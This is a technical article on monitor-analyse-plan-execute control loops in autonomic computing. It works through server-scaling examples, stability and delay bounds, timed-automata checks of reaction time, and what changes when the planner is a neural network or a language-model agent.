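# Runtime monitoring and control loops for AI agents with learned planners

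## What a monitor, analyse, plan and execute loop is and what it can promise

Autonomic computing is an approach to building computer systems that manage themselves. People set the goals, and software handles routine configuration, tuning and repair. The standard design is a feedback loop, called the MAPE-K loop, that monitors a system, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, with all four steps sharing a store of knowledge. For most of the field's history, people wrote the planning rules, and engineers could use control theory, the mathematics of feedback, to predict a good deal about how the loop would behave. Developers now also use trained neural networks for planning, from small control policies to large language models. Which of the earlier guarantees still hold with a learned planner is partly an open question, and the answer depends on what the original loop guaranteed.

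### Origins at IBM

On 8 March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, told the National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the most important challenge facing the computer industry. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi (2003) reported that companies spent a third to a half of their computing budgets preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40 per cent of outages. They did not blame the operators, who had seconds to make decisions about systems too complicated to understand. Horn called his remedy autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM published a manifesto in October 2001. The company coined the term, but Huebscher and McCann point out in their survey of the field that the ideas of self-management were older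 and that much of the theory came from control engineering.

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), is the paper that most later work cites. It describes a system made of many "autonomic elements", each a piece of ordinary hardware or software with a manager attached. The manager is a loop of four stages around a body of knowledge. Kephart and Chess expected trust to grow gradually, with the software first collecting information for human administrators, later advising them, and only then taking over the lower-level decisions.

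Two of Kephart and Chess's warnings apply directly to learned planners. Automation at this scale would reduce human error but magnify the consequences of any mistake in stating the goals. And when many elements learn at once, each adapts to the others, so the usual theory of learning in a fixed environment no longer applies. There were no guarantees of convergence in such cases, they wrote, and researchers had already observed instability.

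### The four stages and the shared knowledge

The loop controls a managed system, such as a server fleet, a database or a robot. Sensors report on the system and effectors change it. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture*, a 2004 lecture by IBM's Telford, describes the four stages. Monitor collects details and organises them into situations worth analysing. Analyse determines whether anything needs to change. Plan creates or selects a way of making the change, and execute carries it out. Monitor passes a symptom to analyse, analyse passes a type of change to plan, and plan passes a plan to execute.

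The stages share knowledge that includes the operator's policies, a list of known symptoms with their remedies, and a record of past actions. It may also include models of the managed system that predict the effects of a change. Telford gives the example of a policy for a server that should be running a certain application. The monitor receives a message that the application has stopped and confirms the state of the service. The analysis then checks the policy's conditions and business value, and the plan is to restart the application.

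Because the stages exchange defined outputs, an engineer can easily install a learned planner without changing the other stages. Researchers still classify results by stage, as the survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) does with its literature.

### One turn of the loop, with numbers

One example, almost as old as the field, is a web service that adds or removes servers to hold its response time at a target. IBM demonstrated a version that Telford (2004), in *Autonomic Computing in Action*, called dynamic surge protection. It used a traffic forecaster in the analyse stage and a performance model in the plan stage. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, includes such a loop as a standard feature. Researchers test new planners on SWIM, a simulated web service whose server pool can grow and shrink. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation*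 (2026) still uses SWIM.

Suppose that each server can handle 10 requests per second, and that the service follows the simplest model of a queue. With $\lambda$ requests per second spread evenly over $n$ servers, the average response time in seconds is

$$R = \frac{1}{10 - \lambda/n}$$

as long as $\lambda/n$ stays below 10. Above that, requests arrive faster than the servers can clear them and the queue grows without limit. The target is 500 milliseconds. The operator allows between 2 and 10 servers, the loop runs every 15 seconds, and a new server needs 60 seconds to start. At 30 requests per second, four servers give a response time of 400 milliseconds, and nothing needs doing.

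Now the load rises to 36 requests per second. The monitor reads the load, the server count and the response time, which has climbed to 1,000 milliseconds. The analysis finds that this exceeds the 500-millisecond target and that no new server is already starting, so it concludes that a change is needed. The planner looks for the smallest $n$ that brings $R$ down to 500 milliseconds. This requires $36/n$ to be at most 8, so $n$ must be at least 4.5. The planner chooses five servers, which is within the limits, and the model predicts a response time of 357 milliseconds. The execute stage starts one server and records this in the knowledge.

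Without that record, a planner would count only the four running servers and order another on each of the next three turns, because the monitor will still read about 1,000 milliseconds while the new server starts. Kubernetes also guards against this. According to its *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* page, when Kubernetes scales on processor load it counts a server that is not yet ready as carrying no load, which reduces the next order.

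In control theory, the *state* is everything about the managed system that affects what happens next, which here means the number of running servers and the length of the queue. The rise in traffic is a *disturbance*, a change that comes from outside the loop, and 500 milliseconds is the *target*. The loop is *closed* because it measures the result of its actions and uses the measurement in the next decision. A timetable that adds a server every weekday at nine would be an *open* loop. It acts promptly, but because it doesn't measure anything, it would add the server even on a public holiday.

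Proofs about closed loops often use a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If we can show that the loop always shrinks this number towards zero, we have proved that the system returns to the target without calculating the path it takes. With traffic steady at 36 requests per second, the gap between the number of servers running and the five needed is a natural candidate for this function.

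### Stability, safety and bounded reaction

People who call a loop reliable may mean any of three things. *Stability* means that the system, once disturbed, returns to its target or stays within a known distance of it. *Safety* means that it never enters a forbidden state, whether or not it makes useful progress. *Bounded reaction* means that the loop responds to an event within a stated time or number of steps.

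Bounded reaction is different from a short *settling time*. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) defines settling time as the time from detecting the need for a change to reaching the desired state. In the turn above, the loop responds to the surge within about 15 seconds, but the service needs at least another minute to settle. The paper also notes that settling time has to be measured on the managed system, because only there can anyone see whether the system has reached the desired state.

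A loop can keep two of these promises and break the remaining one. The scaling rule in Kubernetes is short enough to work through by hand:

$$n_{\text{new}} = \left\lceil n \times \frac{\text{current value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Feed it the response time from the example and it asks for $4 \times 1000/500 = 8$ servers. Eight servers bring the response time down to 182 milliseconds, far under the target, so the rule now asks for $8 \times 182/500$, which rounds up to 3. Three servers can clear only 30 requests per second and 36 are arriving. The queue grows, the response time shoots up, and the rule orders far too many servers again. This loop reacts every 15 seconds without fail and never leaves the permitted range of 2 to 10 servers. It has bounded reaction and it is safe with respect to that range, but it never settles.

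The Kubernetes documentation calls such fluctuation "flapping". One of its remedies is to use the highest recommendation from the past five minutes when removing servers, which in this case would only postpone the drop to three. Changing the measurement works better. If the same rule is given the processor load, which is 90 per cent on four servers, and a target of 75 per cent, it calculates that five servers are needed. The load then falls to 72 per cent, and the rule makes no further change because by default it ignores deviations of less than a tenth. Processor load is inversely proportional to the number of servers, as the rule assumes, but response time is not. Stability therefore depends on both the rule and the managed system, and nobody can certify it by inspecting the planner alone. Stability proofs establish exactly how strongly a loop may react and how much delay it can tolerate.

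A stable loop can still fail on safety. Suppose traffic jumps to 44 requests per second while four servers are running, and the operator forbids any response time above two seconds. The four servers fall behind by 4 requests every second. Even if the loop immediately orders two more, 240 requests pile up during the minute they take to start, and a request that arrives at the end of that minute waits about six seconds. With six servers, the backlog clears in a further 15 seconds and the response time returns to 375 milliseconds, but the service has spent most of a minute in the forbidden state. No planner could have prevented this by adding servers after the surge began, because the wait exceeds two seconds just 20 seconds into the surge, before new servers could start. Only spare capacity or a forecast would have helped, which is presumably why IBM's demonstration had a forecaster.

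The promises such a loop can make come mostly from control theory, and they hold only under certain conditions. Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning*, credit control theory with formal ways to check stability and to work out which changes to the system would preserve a property such as settling time. Engineers can run these checks before deployment and without data, as long as a linear model describes the system well enough near its operating point. Software is often hard to describe this way, because it has no physical laws to start from and because an adaptation may restructure the system instead of adjusting a parameter. Weyns and colleagues argue that MAPE-style planning works better in such cases. Their design for a cloud service combines the two, with a MAPE layer that decides the number of machines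 over minutes and simple controllers beneath it.

### When the planner is a neural network

The term "learned planner" covers two different things. One is a small trained policy, a network that takes a few measurements and returns an action. For the web service, it would take the load, the server count and the response time, and return a number of servers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score, often in a simulator of the system it will control. The idea predates language models. *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes an earlier proposal by Nascimento and Lucena to replace the analyse and plan stages with one neural network that connects the sensors to the effector. After training, such a policy normally returns the same action for the same input and takes nearly the same time on each input.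 Weyns and colleagues note that building hard limits into reinforcement learning is not always straightforward, whereas model predictive control, which optimises over a forecast of the system, accepts them directly.

The other sort is the language-model agent, a large language model that acts through tools in repeated steps. It thinks, calls a tool, reads the result and decides again until a stop condition holds, a pattern that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) traces back to the MAPE-K loop. The agent was not trained on this particular web service and works from general training and a written description of the task. In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that ran the whole loop through five tools with a system in which ordinary code did the monitoring and executing and called the language model only to analyse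 and plan. The stages stay visibly separate in the second system but merge into the model's own sequence of steps in the agent, so an engineer who wants to check the agent's plan before execution has to do it when the agent calls a tool.

Neither sort of network gives an engineer a readable rule. An engineer can find the flaw in the scaling formula above with pencil and paper because the formula fits on one line. A network has only weights to inspect, so an engineer must run it on many inputs or use special software to reason about it. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which a language model writes a list of rules and a model checker verifies the list before the loop reuses it. A model checker is a program that examines every behaviour a model of the system allows. The language model does its work in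 advance, so the loop itself runs readable rules.

Language models also normally pick each word with some randomness, so identical measurements may lead to different plans, and some plans will be malformed or will break a limit. Writing the limit into the instructions does not enforce it. Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, ran SWIM with a language model whose instructions specified one to three servers, and they still sent every plan through a separate verifier and kept a fixed fast rule for emergencies. Kara and colleagues had ordinary code reject unusable output and skip that turn. Skipping protects the managed system from a bad command, but the loop does not respond at all on that turn, so it becomes safer but loses bounded reaction.

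Thinking time also varies. In tests by Kara and colleagues on a simulated sensor network and a simulated malware outbreak, hand-written rules took about 2 milliseconds per turn. Language models called only to analyse and plan took 1 to 9 seconds at the median, and agents took 11 to 45 seconds. Some agent turns were much slower, because the model decides how many tool calls to make. Both testbeds could tolerate such delays. These were small open models on a single workstation, so the absolute figures will differ elsewhere, but *KARL* (2026) also reports a wide spread for an agent trained to search for information. Over 2,700 runs, the median total time was 17.6 seconds and the 99th percentile was 146.8 seconds. The task was question answering rather than control, but a control loop with the same distribution and a 15-second cycle would miss its deadline more than half the time. About one turn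 in a hundred would overrun at least nine deadlines in a row.

The delay affects the managed system. In the surge to 44 requests per second, a planner that takes 45 seconds to produce a plan allows the queue to grow by another 180 requests, and the longest wait rises from about 6 seconds to more than 10, even if the plan is the right one.

Several kinds of evidence can support claims about what a loop will do, and they differ in reach even when the work is done perfectly. A mathematical proof about a fixed rule covers every disturbance its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tried, but it is only as accurate as its model of the managed system. A proof can also cover a learned planner by assuming limits on the planner's errors and delays, or by putting a checked fallback behind it. Such a proof holds for any network, provided the limits or the check hold in practice. Computer verification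 can establish how one particular network behaves over a whole range of inputs, but only for networks and properties that the software can handle. Probabilistic guarantees bound how often failures occur, provided future cases resemble the tested ones. Testbed experiments can expose failures and compare planners under equal conditions, but a run without failures does not rule out failure on the next one. Records from deployed loops include faults that nobody thought to model, but they are limited to what has happened so far and what operators chose to publish.

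## Stability proofs for loops with a fixed control rule

A stability proof for a fixed rule derives how the error changes from one turn of the loop to the next, using the rule and a model of how the managed system responds to it. For the web service with the 500-millisecond target, the derivation takes only a few lines.

### The simplest proof

Let $e(k)$ be the error on turn $k$, meaning the target response time minus the measured one. Near the target, each extra server changes the response time by a roughly constant amount, $b$. On every turn the controller adds $K$ times the error to the number of servers, where $K$ is a fixed number that engineers call the gain. Suppose for now that traffic is steady, that new servers start at once and that the service can use fractions of a server. In one turn the response time changes by $bK$ times the error, so

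$$e(k+1) = e(k) - bK\,e(k) = (1-g)\,e(k), \qquad g = bK$$

After $k$ turns the error is $(1-g)^k$ times its starting value. This goes to zero exactly when $1-g$ lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable exactly when $g$ lies between 0 and 2. For these values of $g$, the squared error is a Lyapunov function, since every turn multiplies it by $(1-g)^2$, which is less than 1.

The number $g$ is the share of the error that the controller removes on each turn. At $g = 0.5$ the error halves every turn and is below 2 per cent of its starting value after six turns, or 90 seconds on a 15-second cycle. At $g = 1$ the error is gone in one turn. Between 1 and 2 the controller overcorrects, so the response time alternates above and below the target while getting closer to it. At 2 the swings stay the same size, and above 2 they grow.

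With 36 requests per second, the queue formula puts $b$ at about −0.44 seconds per server when the response time is on target. It is negative because extra servers shorten the response time, so $K$ has to be negative too. A gain of −1.125 servers per second of error gives $g = 0.5$. If the response time is 100 milliseconds too long, the controller adds about a ninth of a server and removes 50 of them. (A real service has whole servers, and the exact target would need 4.5, which is one reason why practical loops stop correcting once the error is small.)

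The same arithmetic explains why the Kubernetes scaling rule never settled when it used response time as its measurement. The rule multiplies the number of servers by the ratio of the measured value to the target. With $n$ servers at the 500-millisecond target, $b$ is $-2/n$ and the rule behaves like a controller with $K = -2n$, so $g$ is 4 and each turn of the loop triples the error and reverses its sign. With processor load as the measurement, the same rule has $g = 1$, and it found the right number of servers in one step.

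### What delay does to the limit

Now suppose that corrections arrive late, so that the one taking effect on a given turn reflects the error from $d$ turns earlier:

$$e(k+1) = e(k) - g\,e(k-d)$$

The setting $g = 1$ was ideal with no delay, but with a delay of one turn the errors cycle through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone.

To find the limit for any delay, try solutions of the form $e(k) = z^k$, where $z$ may be a complex number. They have to satisfy

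$$z^d(1-z) = g$$

and the loop is stable when every such $z$ has size less than 1. For very small $g$ this is true, since one solution lies just below 1 and the others lie near 0. As $g$ grows, the loop stays stable until some solution reaches size exactly 1, so that $z = e^{i\theta}$ and the error swings for ever by the same amount. At that point $1-z$ has size $2\sin(\theta/2)$ and angle $\theta/2 - \pi/2$. Because $g$ is a positive real number, the angles of $z^d$ and $1-z$ must cancel, which gives $d\theta + \theta/2 = \pi/2$ and hence $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$. (The angles may also add up to a whole number of full circles, but those solutions need a larger $g$.) Equating the sizes gives the limit:

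$$g_{\max} = 2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)} = 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

A loop with $g$ just below this limit is stable but oscillates for a long time. To avoid overshoot, $g$ must not exceed $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$, which is much smaller. The table gives both limits and the time the error takes to fall below 2 per cent at the smaller one.

| Delay $d$ (turns) | Loop unstable from $g$ = | Largest $g$ without overshoot | Turns to get below 2% |
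|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 69 |

A slow planner's delay matters as much as the quality of its plans, because a plan that suited the monitor's readings when they were taken can still push the loop into oscillation. If servers take 60 seconds to start, each correction arrives three turns late on a 15-second cycle. The limit on the gain then drops to 0.45, so the gain that halved the error on every turn is already unstable. If the planner also takes 45 seconds to plan, the slowest median that Kara and colleagues measured for agents, the delay grows by three more turns and the limit drops to 0.24. With a delay of ten turns, or two and a half minutes, a loop that must not overshoot needs more than 17 minutes to recover.

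*Control Strategies for Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Filieri, Maggio and colleagues) gives two options for a controller with a slow-acting knob. It can base its actions on a prediction, or wait until the effect of the last action is measurable. Counting the servers that are already starting is a simple form of prediction, and it is only as good as the model behind it. A loop that waits never acts on an out-of-date error, so the limit on $g$ returns to 2, but it corrects less often. With a delay of ten turns it would act every 165 seconds, and at $g = 0.5$ it would need six corrections, or about 16 minutes. It would also not respond to a surge that began just after one measurement until the next. Both remedies, like the formula, assume that the delay is known and constant, which a language model's thinking time is not.

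### The four properties that engineers certify

Stability is usually the first property a control engineer checks, but checking only stability would not rule out the loop that takes 17 minutes. *Feedback Control of Computing Systems* (Hellerstein, Diao and colleagues, 2004) is organised around four properties, abbreviated SASO. A loop is *stable* if bounded inputs produce only bounded outputs. It is *accurate* if the measured output converges to the target, or close enough to it. Its *settling time* should be short enough for it to recover before the workload changes again, and it should not *overshoot* the target. The textbook's example is a server that accepts as much work as it can while keeping its response time under one second. If requests start to need less processing, the controller should let more in without pushing the response time past one second while it adjusts.

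In the simple loop, all four properties follow from $g$. The loop is stable for $g$ between 0 and 2, and it is accurate because the controller keeps adjusting as long as any error remains. The loop settles to within 2 per cent in $\ln 0.02/\ln|1-g|$ turns and does not overshoot if $g$ is at most 1. A proportional controller sets its output in proportion to the current error instead of adding to the previous setting. It needs some error to produce any output, so it usually settles a little off target.

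Cheng and colleagues link all four properties to latency and throughput, but for availability they list settling time and robustness.

*Applying Control Theory to Computing Systems* (Hellerstein, Diao and Parekh, 2004) describes how IBM researchers tried the approach on a commercial email server. The server ran into trouble when it processed too many requests at once. Administrators could not limit that number directly, so they capped the number of connected users and adjusted the cap by hand as activity rose and fell. The researchers automated these adjustments with the rule above, adding $K$ times the error to the cap on each turn. When they raised the target from 15 requests to 25, the server settled slowly with a gain of 0.1 and much sooner with a gain of 1. With a gain of 5, it oscillated wildly and never settled.

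They could then explain all three results with a model. Experiments on the server showed that the number of requests in progress was about 0.43 times its previous value plus 0.47 times the cap, and a second equation described the lag in the measurements. An engineer can use such equations to calculate the loop's *poles*, numbers $p$ for which the error contains a term that behaves like $p^k$. The simple loop has one pole, $1-g$. A loop with several poles is stable if they all have size below 1, and the largest determines the settling time. Hellerstein and colleagues calculated a largest pole of about 0.99 for the gain of 0.1 and about 0.8 for the gain of 1, so the loop with a gain of 1 settles in roughly 20 steps. For the gain of 5, the poles were complex numbers, which produce oscillation. With such a model, an engineer can choose a gain without testing every candidate on the server.

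### Automating the proof

Few software engineers have the training to design a controller with formal guarantees by hand. *Automated design of self-adaptive software with control-theoretical formal guarantees* (Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio, 2014) proposed a method that automatically builds an approximate linear model of a program and a controller for it. The method keeps updating the model as the program runs, to compensate for the initial approximation and for changes in the environment. It was applied to three case studies from different domains, but could handle only one goal at a time.

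Shevtsov, Weyns and Maggio (2019), in *SimCA\**, extended the idea to several goals. Their software first experiments on the running system. For each goal it feeds in a series of trial values, measures the result and fits a coefficient $\alpha$ that plays the part of $b$. It then builds one controller per goal:

$$u(k) = u(k-1) + \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\,e(k-1)$$

This is the rule from the simple proof with $g = 1-p$, and the designer chooses the pole $p$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is right, the loop is stable and accurate and doesn't overshoot. If the system in fact responds $\Delta$ times as strongly as the model predicts, $g$ becomes $\Delta(1-p)$, and the loop stays stable as long as

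$$\Delta < \frac{2}{1-p}$$

which is the robustness bound that Shevtsov and colleagues state. A pole of 0.6 tolerates a model that is wrong by a factor of five and settles in about 8 periods. A pole of 0.9 tolerates a factor of 20 but takes about 37. The designer is trading speed for tolerance of a bad model.

The controllers' outputs then go to the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear optimisation. It searches for a configuration that satisfies every controller and does best on one remaining goal, such as accuracy or energy use. If a goal is out of reach, the software alerts the user and steers towards the nearest achievable value.

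Shevtsov and colleagues tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to scan at least 100 kilometres in ten hours on 5.4 megajoules, as accurately as possible. It divided its time between five sensors, which used from 78 joules per second for the least accurate to 170 for the most accurate. During the mission the experimenters cut the energy budget, made the best sensor consume more and disabled another one. Over 50 runs with a pole of 0.6, the vehicle scanned 121 kilometres on average, came within 135 joules of the final 5.1-megajoule budget, and was just under 90 per cent accurate. The formula from the proof also predicted how long the vehicle would take to adjust its speed. For a rise in scanning speed from 3.14 to 3.58 metres per second, it gives about 17 periods to come within 2 per cent of the new speed at a pole of 0.9, and the experimenters observed 17. At a pole of 0.6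 it gives between three and four, and they saw the speed rise almost immediately.

The vehicle is an easy case, though. Its average energy use is a weighted average of the sensors' rates, so a linear model fits almost by construction. (Shevtsov, Weyns and Maggio, in *Keep it SIMPLEX*, had extended the task to 25 combinations of sensors, which makes the optimisation larger but no less linear.)

The other, more demanding test simulated a wireless sensor network on a university campus in Leuven, with radio interference based on field measurements. The network had to lose no more than 5 per cent of its packets, averaged over 12 hours, and use as little energy as possible. Running every device at full power, the conservative practice in industry, lost 2.9 per cent. The controllers lost 4.2 per cent and used less than half the energy. When the experimenters tightened the limit to 2 per cent, the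 full-power configuration exceeded it, while the controllers lost 1.3 per cent. A MAPE loop without control theory, which used model checking to compare 108 configurations before each choice, also met both limits, losing 4.0 and 1.8 per cent.

The controllers in this test used a pole of 0.9 and acted every 80 minutes, so 37 periods take about two days. They are guaranteed to settle, but on their own they would need several times the 12-hour window to fully absorb a large change.

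A controller can be tuned automatically without a stability proof. *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* (Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) used an evolutionary search to tune the controller of a prototype network of medical sensors. Overshoot and steady-state error stayed under 3 per cent and every run was stable. Unlike the bound on $\Delta$, these measurements don't show how wrong the model could be before the loop failed.

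### Whether software can have a model

All of these proofs depend on $b$, and the main objection to them is that there are no physical laws from which to derive it. Cámara, Weyns and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties*, list the need for a precise model among the main challenges of applying control theory to software. Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio add that computer systems are usually non-linear, with varying workloads and a mixture of components. In their survey of control strategies, Filieri and colleagues report that most attempts to apply off-the-shelf control theory to software had achieved very limited results, mostly tailored to one application.

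Defenders reply that the model doesn't have to come from physics. Hellerstein and colleagues use queueing theory in their textbook where other control books use Newton's laws, and the email server's equations came from measurements alone. A controller that stays stable when $b$ is wrong by a factor of five also needs only a rough estimate of $b$, and feedback corrects the remaining error.

I find this reply convincing near a fixed operating point and much less so away from one.

 

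For example, suppose the operator of the web service relaxes its target from 500 milliseconds to one second. Four servers are now enough, but they run at 90 per cent load, where a small change in capacity has a large effect on the queue. The value of $b$ goes from −0.44 to −2.25 seconds per server, about five times as steep. A controller tuned to $g = 0.5$ tolerates only a fourfold increase in steepness. With the new target $g$ is about 2.5 and the loop oscillates, even though the target is easier to meet. Hellerstein and colleagues therefore describe stability only within an *operating region*, a set of workloads and settings.

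A change in workload can move a system out of its region just as easily. In *Regulating Response Time in an Autonomic Computing System*, Venkatarama and Chandra Sekaran (2010) fitted a model to a simulated web server and calculated that a proportional controller would be stable for gains between −3.1 and 2.5. They warned that the model might not hold if the workload changed. They also built a fuzzy controller, which follows rules such as "if the error is large, make a large change" and needs no model. It regulated response time about as well, but without a model they could not calculate a stable range for it.

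The usual answer is to keep refitting the model. The SimCA\* software adjusts its coefficients continuously and starts a new round of experiments after a drastic change. This is safe in the simple loop, because every turn shrinks the error as long as $g$ stays between 0 and 2, even if $g$ changes between turns. The argument fails when there are delays, and switching between rules that are each stable can then make the loop unstable. Shevtsov and colleagues also state that their guarantees apply only once the controllers are in place, which happens after the initial experiments. In the underwater mission, those experiments took more than half an hour of the ten hours.

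Engineers can also make software easier to model. When IBM's database team wanted to limit how much backups and other maintenance jobs slowed down customers' work, Hellerstein, Diao and Parekh found no good way to control the jobs and no direct way to measure the slowdown. Operating-system priorities controlled access to the processor, but backups mostly used the disks. So the researchers added code that made each job sleep for an adjustable time, and estimated the slowdown by modeling how customers' work would run if the jobs slept constantly. IBM shipped the result in version 8.1 of its database.

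Refitting does not help when the planner can change the structure of the system. SimCA\* gives no guarantee if the architecture changes, and it assumes that components do not appear or disappear and that adaptations take effect much faster than the environment changes. A language-model agent that can restart services, reroute traffic or edit configuration files has no single $b$. A slow agent also violates the speed assumption.

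### Stability as a formula that software can check

A stability proof applies to a design, but programmers may alter the code that implements it. *Towards Mapping Control Theory and Software Engineering Properties using Specification Patterns* (Caldas, Ghzouli et al., 2021) describes how the Scuderia Ferrari racing team works in one-week cycles. Control experts design a controller, tools turn the design into C code, and software engineers then optimise that code by hand, which can introduce faults. To check whether the code still has the property the experts proved, someone has to state that property in a language that software-checking tools accept.

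That language is usually temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always ($\Box$) or eventually ($\Diamond$) while a program runs. Caldas and colleagues express stability as

$$\Diamond\Box\,\big(|y - y^\circ| \le \alpha\big)$$

which means that the output $y$ eventually comes within a margin $\alpha$ of its resting value $y^\circ$ and stays there. Cámara and colleagues use a different formula, closer to the control engineer's definition. If the output starts within a small distance of the target, it always remains within a given, possibly larger, distance. A loop that oscillates gently for ever can satisfy the second formula while failing the first with a tighter margin, so "stable" can mean different things in two verified systems.

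Settling time is harder to translate because it is a quantity, not a yes-or-no property. Cámara and colleagues add up the time until the output is in its band for good. The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm could not evaluate this formula directly, so the researchers propose labelling the states in a finite record of the run beforehand, so that "for good" becomes "until the record ends". Their exercise also exposed an easy mistake, which is to set the controller's target at the threshold that a service's response time must stay below. The target has to be lower, because a loop that settles by oscillating around it would otherwise break the requirement on every swing.

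Caldas and colleagues tested their translation on an adaptive cruise control of their own design, which switches between one controller for speed and another for distance. They generated C++ code from the design and ran a model checker on it for three starting situations. The car was always at a safe distance in the first, began too close but recovered in the second, and approached a slower car too fast to recover in the third. The checker's result was correct each time, and each run took under four seconds and about 325 megabytes of memory.

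This check covered three starting points, while a proof for the simple loop covers every starting error. Caldas and colleagues also changed the formula for the cruise control. They dropped the absolute value and required only that the gap to the car ahead eventually stay larger than the safe distance by a margin. A car that stopped and let the other drive away would satisfy this formula, so the model checker verified something closer to safety than to stability.

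## Proofs that the loop reacts within a time limit

The stability proofs for fixed rules measure time in turns of the loop, but operators usually need a limit in seconds. When traffic on the web service jumps to 44 requests per second, the wait passes the forbidden two seconds 20 seconds later, long before a new server can start. The service may also be able to leave optional content, such as recommendations, out of its pages, which immediately reduces the work needed for every request. In that case, the loop can keep the service out of the forbidden state if it always makes this change within 20 seconds of the surge.

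### The longest possible reaction

The worst time for a surge to begin is just after the monitor takes a reading. The turn in progress works from the old reading, and a new reading comes a full period later. The next turn then has to pass through all four stages, each of which may be as slow as it can be:

$$R_{\max} = T + C_M + C_A + C_P + C_E$$

Here $T$ is the period, and the four $C$ terms are the longest times that the monitor, analyse, plan and execute stages can take. Suppose monitoring takes at most 1 second, analysis and planning at most 0.1 seconds each, and execution at most 0.8 seconds. With a 15-second period, the loop acts within 17 seconds of any surge. By then 68 requests are waiting and the newest has a delay of 1.7 seconds, so the service stays within its limit with 3 seconds to spare.

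The formula assumes that each turn ends before the next is due. If turns take longer than the period, and the loop starts a new turn as soon as the last one finishes, the worst-case reaction time is twice the length of a turn, because one whole turn can pass before the new reading and acting on it takes another. The formula also assumes that the loop acts on the first high reading. A loop that waits for a second one, to avoid reacting to noise, needs another 15 seconds and misses the limit.

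Engineers can shorten the period to get a faster reaction, but the loop then has to make smaller corrections to the number of servers on each turn. With an 8-second period, the worst-case reaction time drops to 10 seconds. However, the 60 seconds that a server needs to start now span eight turns instead of four, and the limit on the gain falls from 0.45 to 0.21.

The mean reaction time makes the original loop look much better than it is. If surges are equally likely at any moment and the stages usually take 1 second in total, the mean is 8.5 seconds. But the loop would break a 10-second limit on 40 per cent of surges, the ones that begin in the first 6 seconds after a reading.

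Planning times have outliers too. Moreno, Cámara and colleagues (2015), in *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, used a model checker as the planner for an auction website. Apart from a few outliers, its decisions took less than 3 seconds, but the first decision in each run took close to 5, probably because the program was not yet cached. They left those first decisions out of their plot of running times. This was harmless in a loop with a 60-second period, but in the web service the same planner could exceed the time limit on its first decision after every restart. The worst case could also be longer than 5 seconds, which is only the longest time observed in a handful of runs.

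### Checking the limit with timed automata

Adding up five numbers is enough for one loop on one machine. When several loops share a processor, or the stages run on different machines and wait for each other's messages, the worst case is hard to find by hand, so engineers use a model checker.

They first describe the loop as a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition may require a clock to have reached some value, and may reset it. A state may forbid the automaton to stay beyond a limit. In the web service, the planning state would have a clock that starts at zero on entry and a rule that the automaton must leave by 0.1 seconds. A second automaton would produce a surge at an arbitrary moment. The property to check is a *bounded response*:

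$$\Box\,\big(\text{overload} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le D}\ \text{corrective action}\big)$$

In words, every overload leads to a corrective action within $D$ seconds.

Clocks can take infinitely many values, so the model checker groups the values into ranges that permit the same transitions and checks every range. The result covers a surge at any instant of the period and every combination of stage times up to their limits. For the web service, the checker would confirm the property for $D = 17$ but return a counterexample for $D = 16$, in which a surge comes just after a reading and every stage takes its maximum time. Cámara and colleagues' formulas for settling time use a model that samples time in fixed steps, so any limit derived from it is accurate only to within one step.

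*MAPE-K Formal Templates to Rigorously Design Behaviors for Self-Adaptive Systems* (de la Iglesia and Weyns, 2015) provides templates for the four stages, with matching properties to verify, so that engineers don't have to draw these automata from scratch. In its worked example, a mobile learning application, groups of phones need a certain number of working GPS receivers for a school exercise. Every 5 time units, the analyse stage compares the number of receivers in use with the number required. The plan stage runs every 2 time units, and if a group is short of receivers, it keeps searching for a free phone until it finds one.

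If messages and calculations take no time, the search begins at most 7 time units after a receiver fails. The properties in the example require only that an incomplete group *eventually* becomes complete, however long that takes, and they assume that a free receiver will eventually become available. To check the 7-unit limit, an engineer can add a clock that restarts when a receiver fails and use the checker to test whether the clock ever passes 7 before the search begins.

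A proof of this kind applies to the real loop only if the model's assumptions hold. The longest time each stage can take is an input to the checker, so if planning once takes 5 seconds when the model allows 0.1, the proof doesn't cover that loop. The program also has to behave like the model. *ActivFORMS* removes much of the risk of a mismatch by running the verified automata directly on a virtual machine, so nobody has to translate them into code by hand. It was tested on a building-security network in Leuven, where the loop also checks its adaptation goals while running. It does this with statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many simulated runs and therefore gives less certainty than an exhaustive search.

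### Actions that take time to work

Leaving out recommendations meets the 20-second limit only because it takes effect immediately. Moreno and colleagues call the time between starting an action and seeing its effect *tactic latency*. Starting a server can take minutes, and updating the software on a wireless sensor can take more than a minute. This latency adds to the loop's own reaction time, so in the web service a new server may not help until 77 seconds after the surge.

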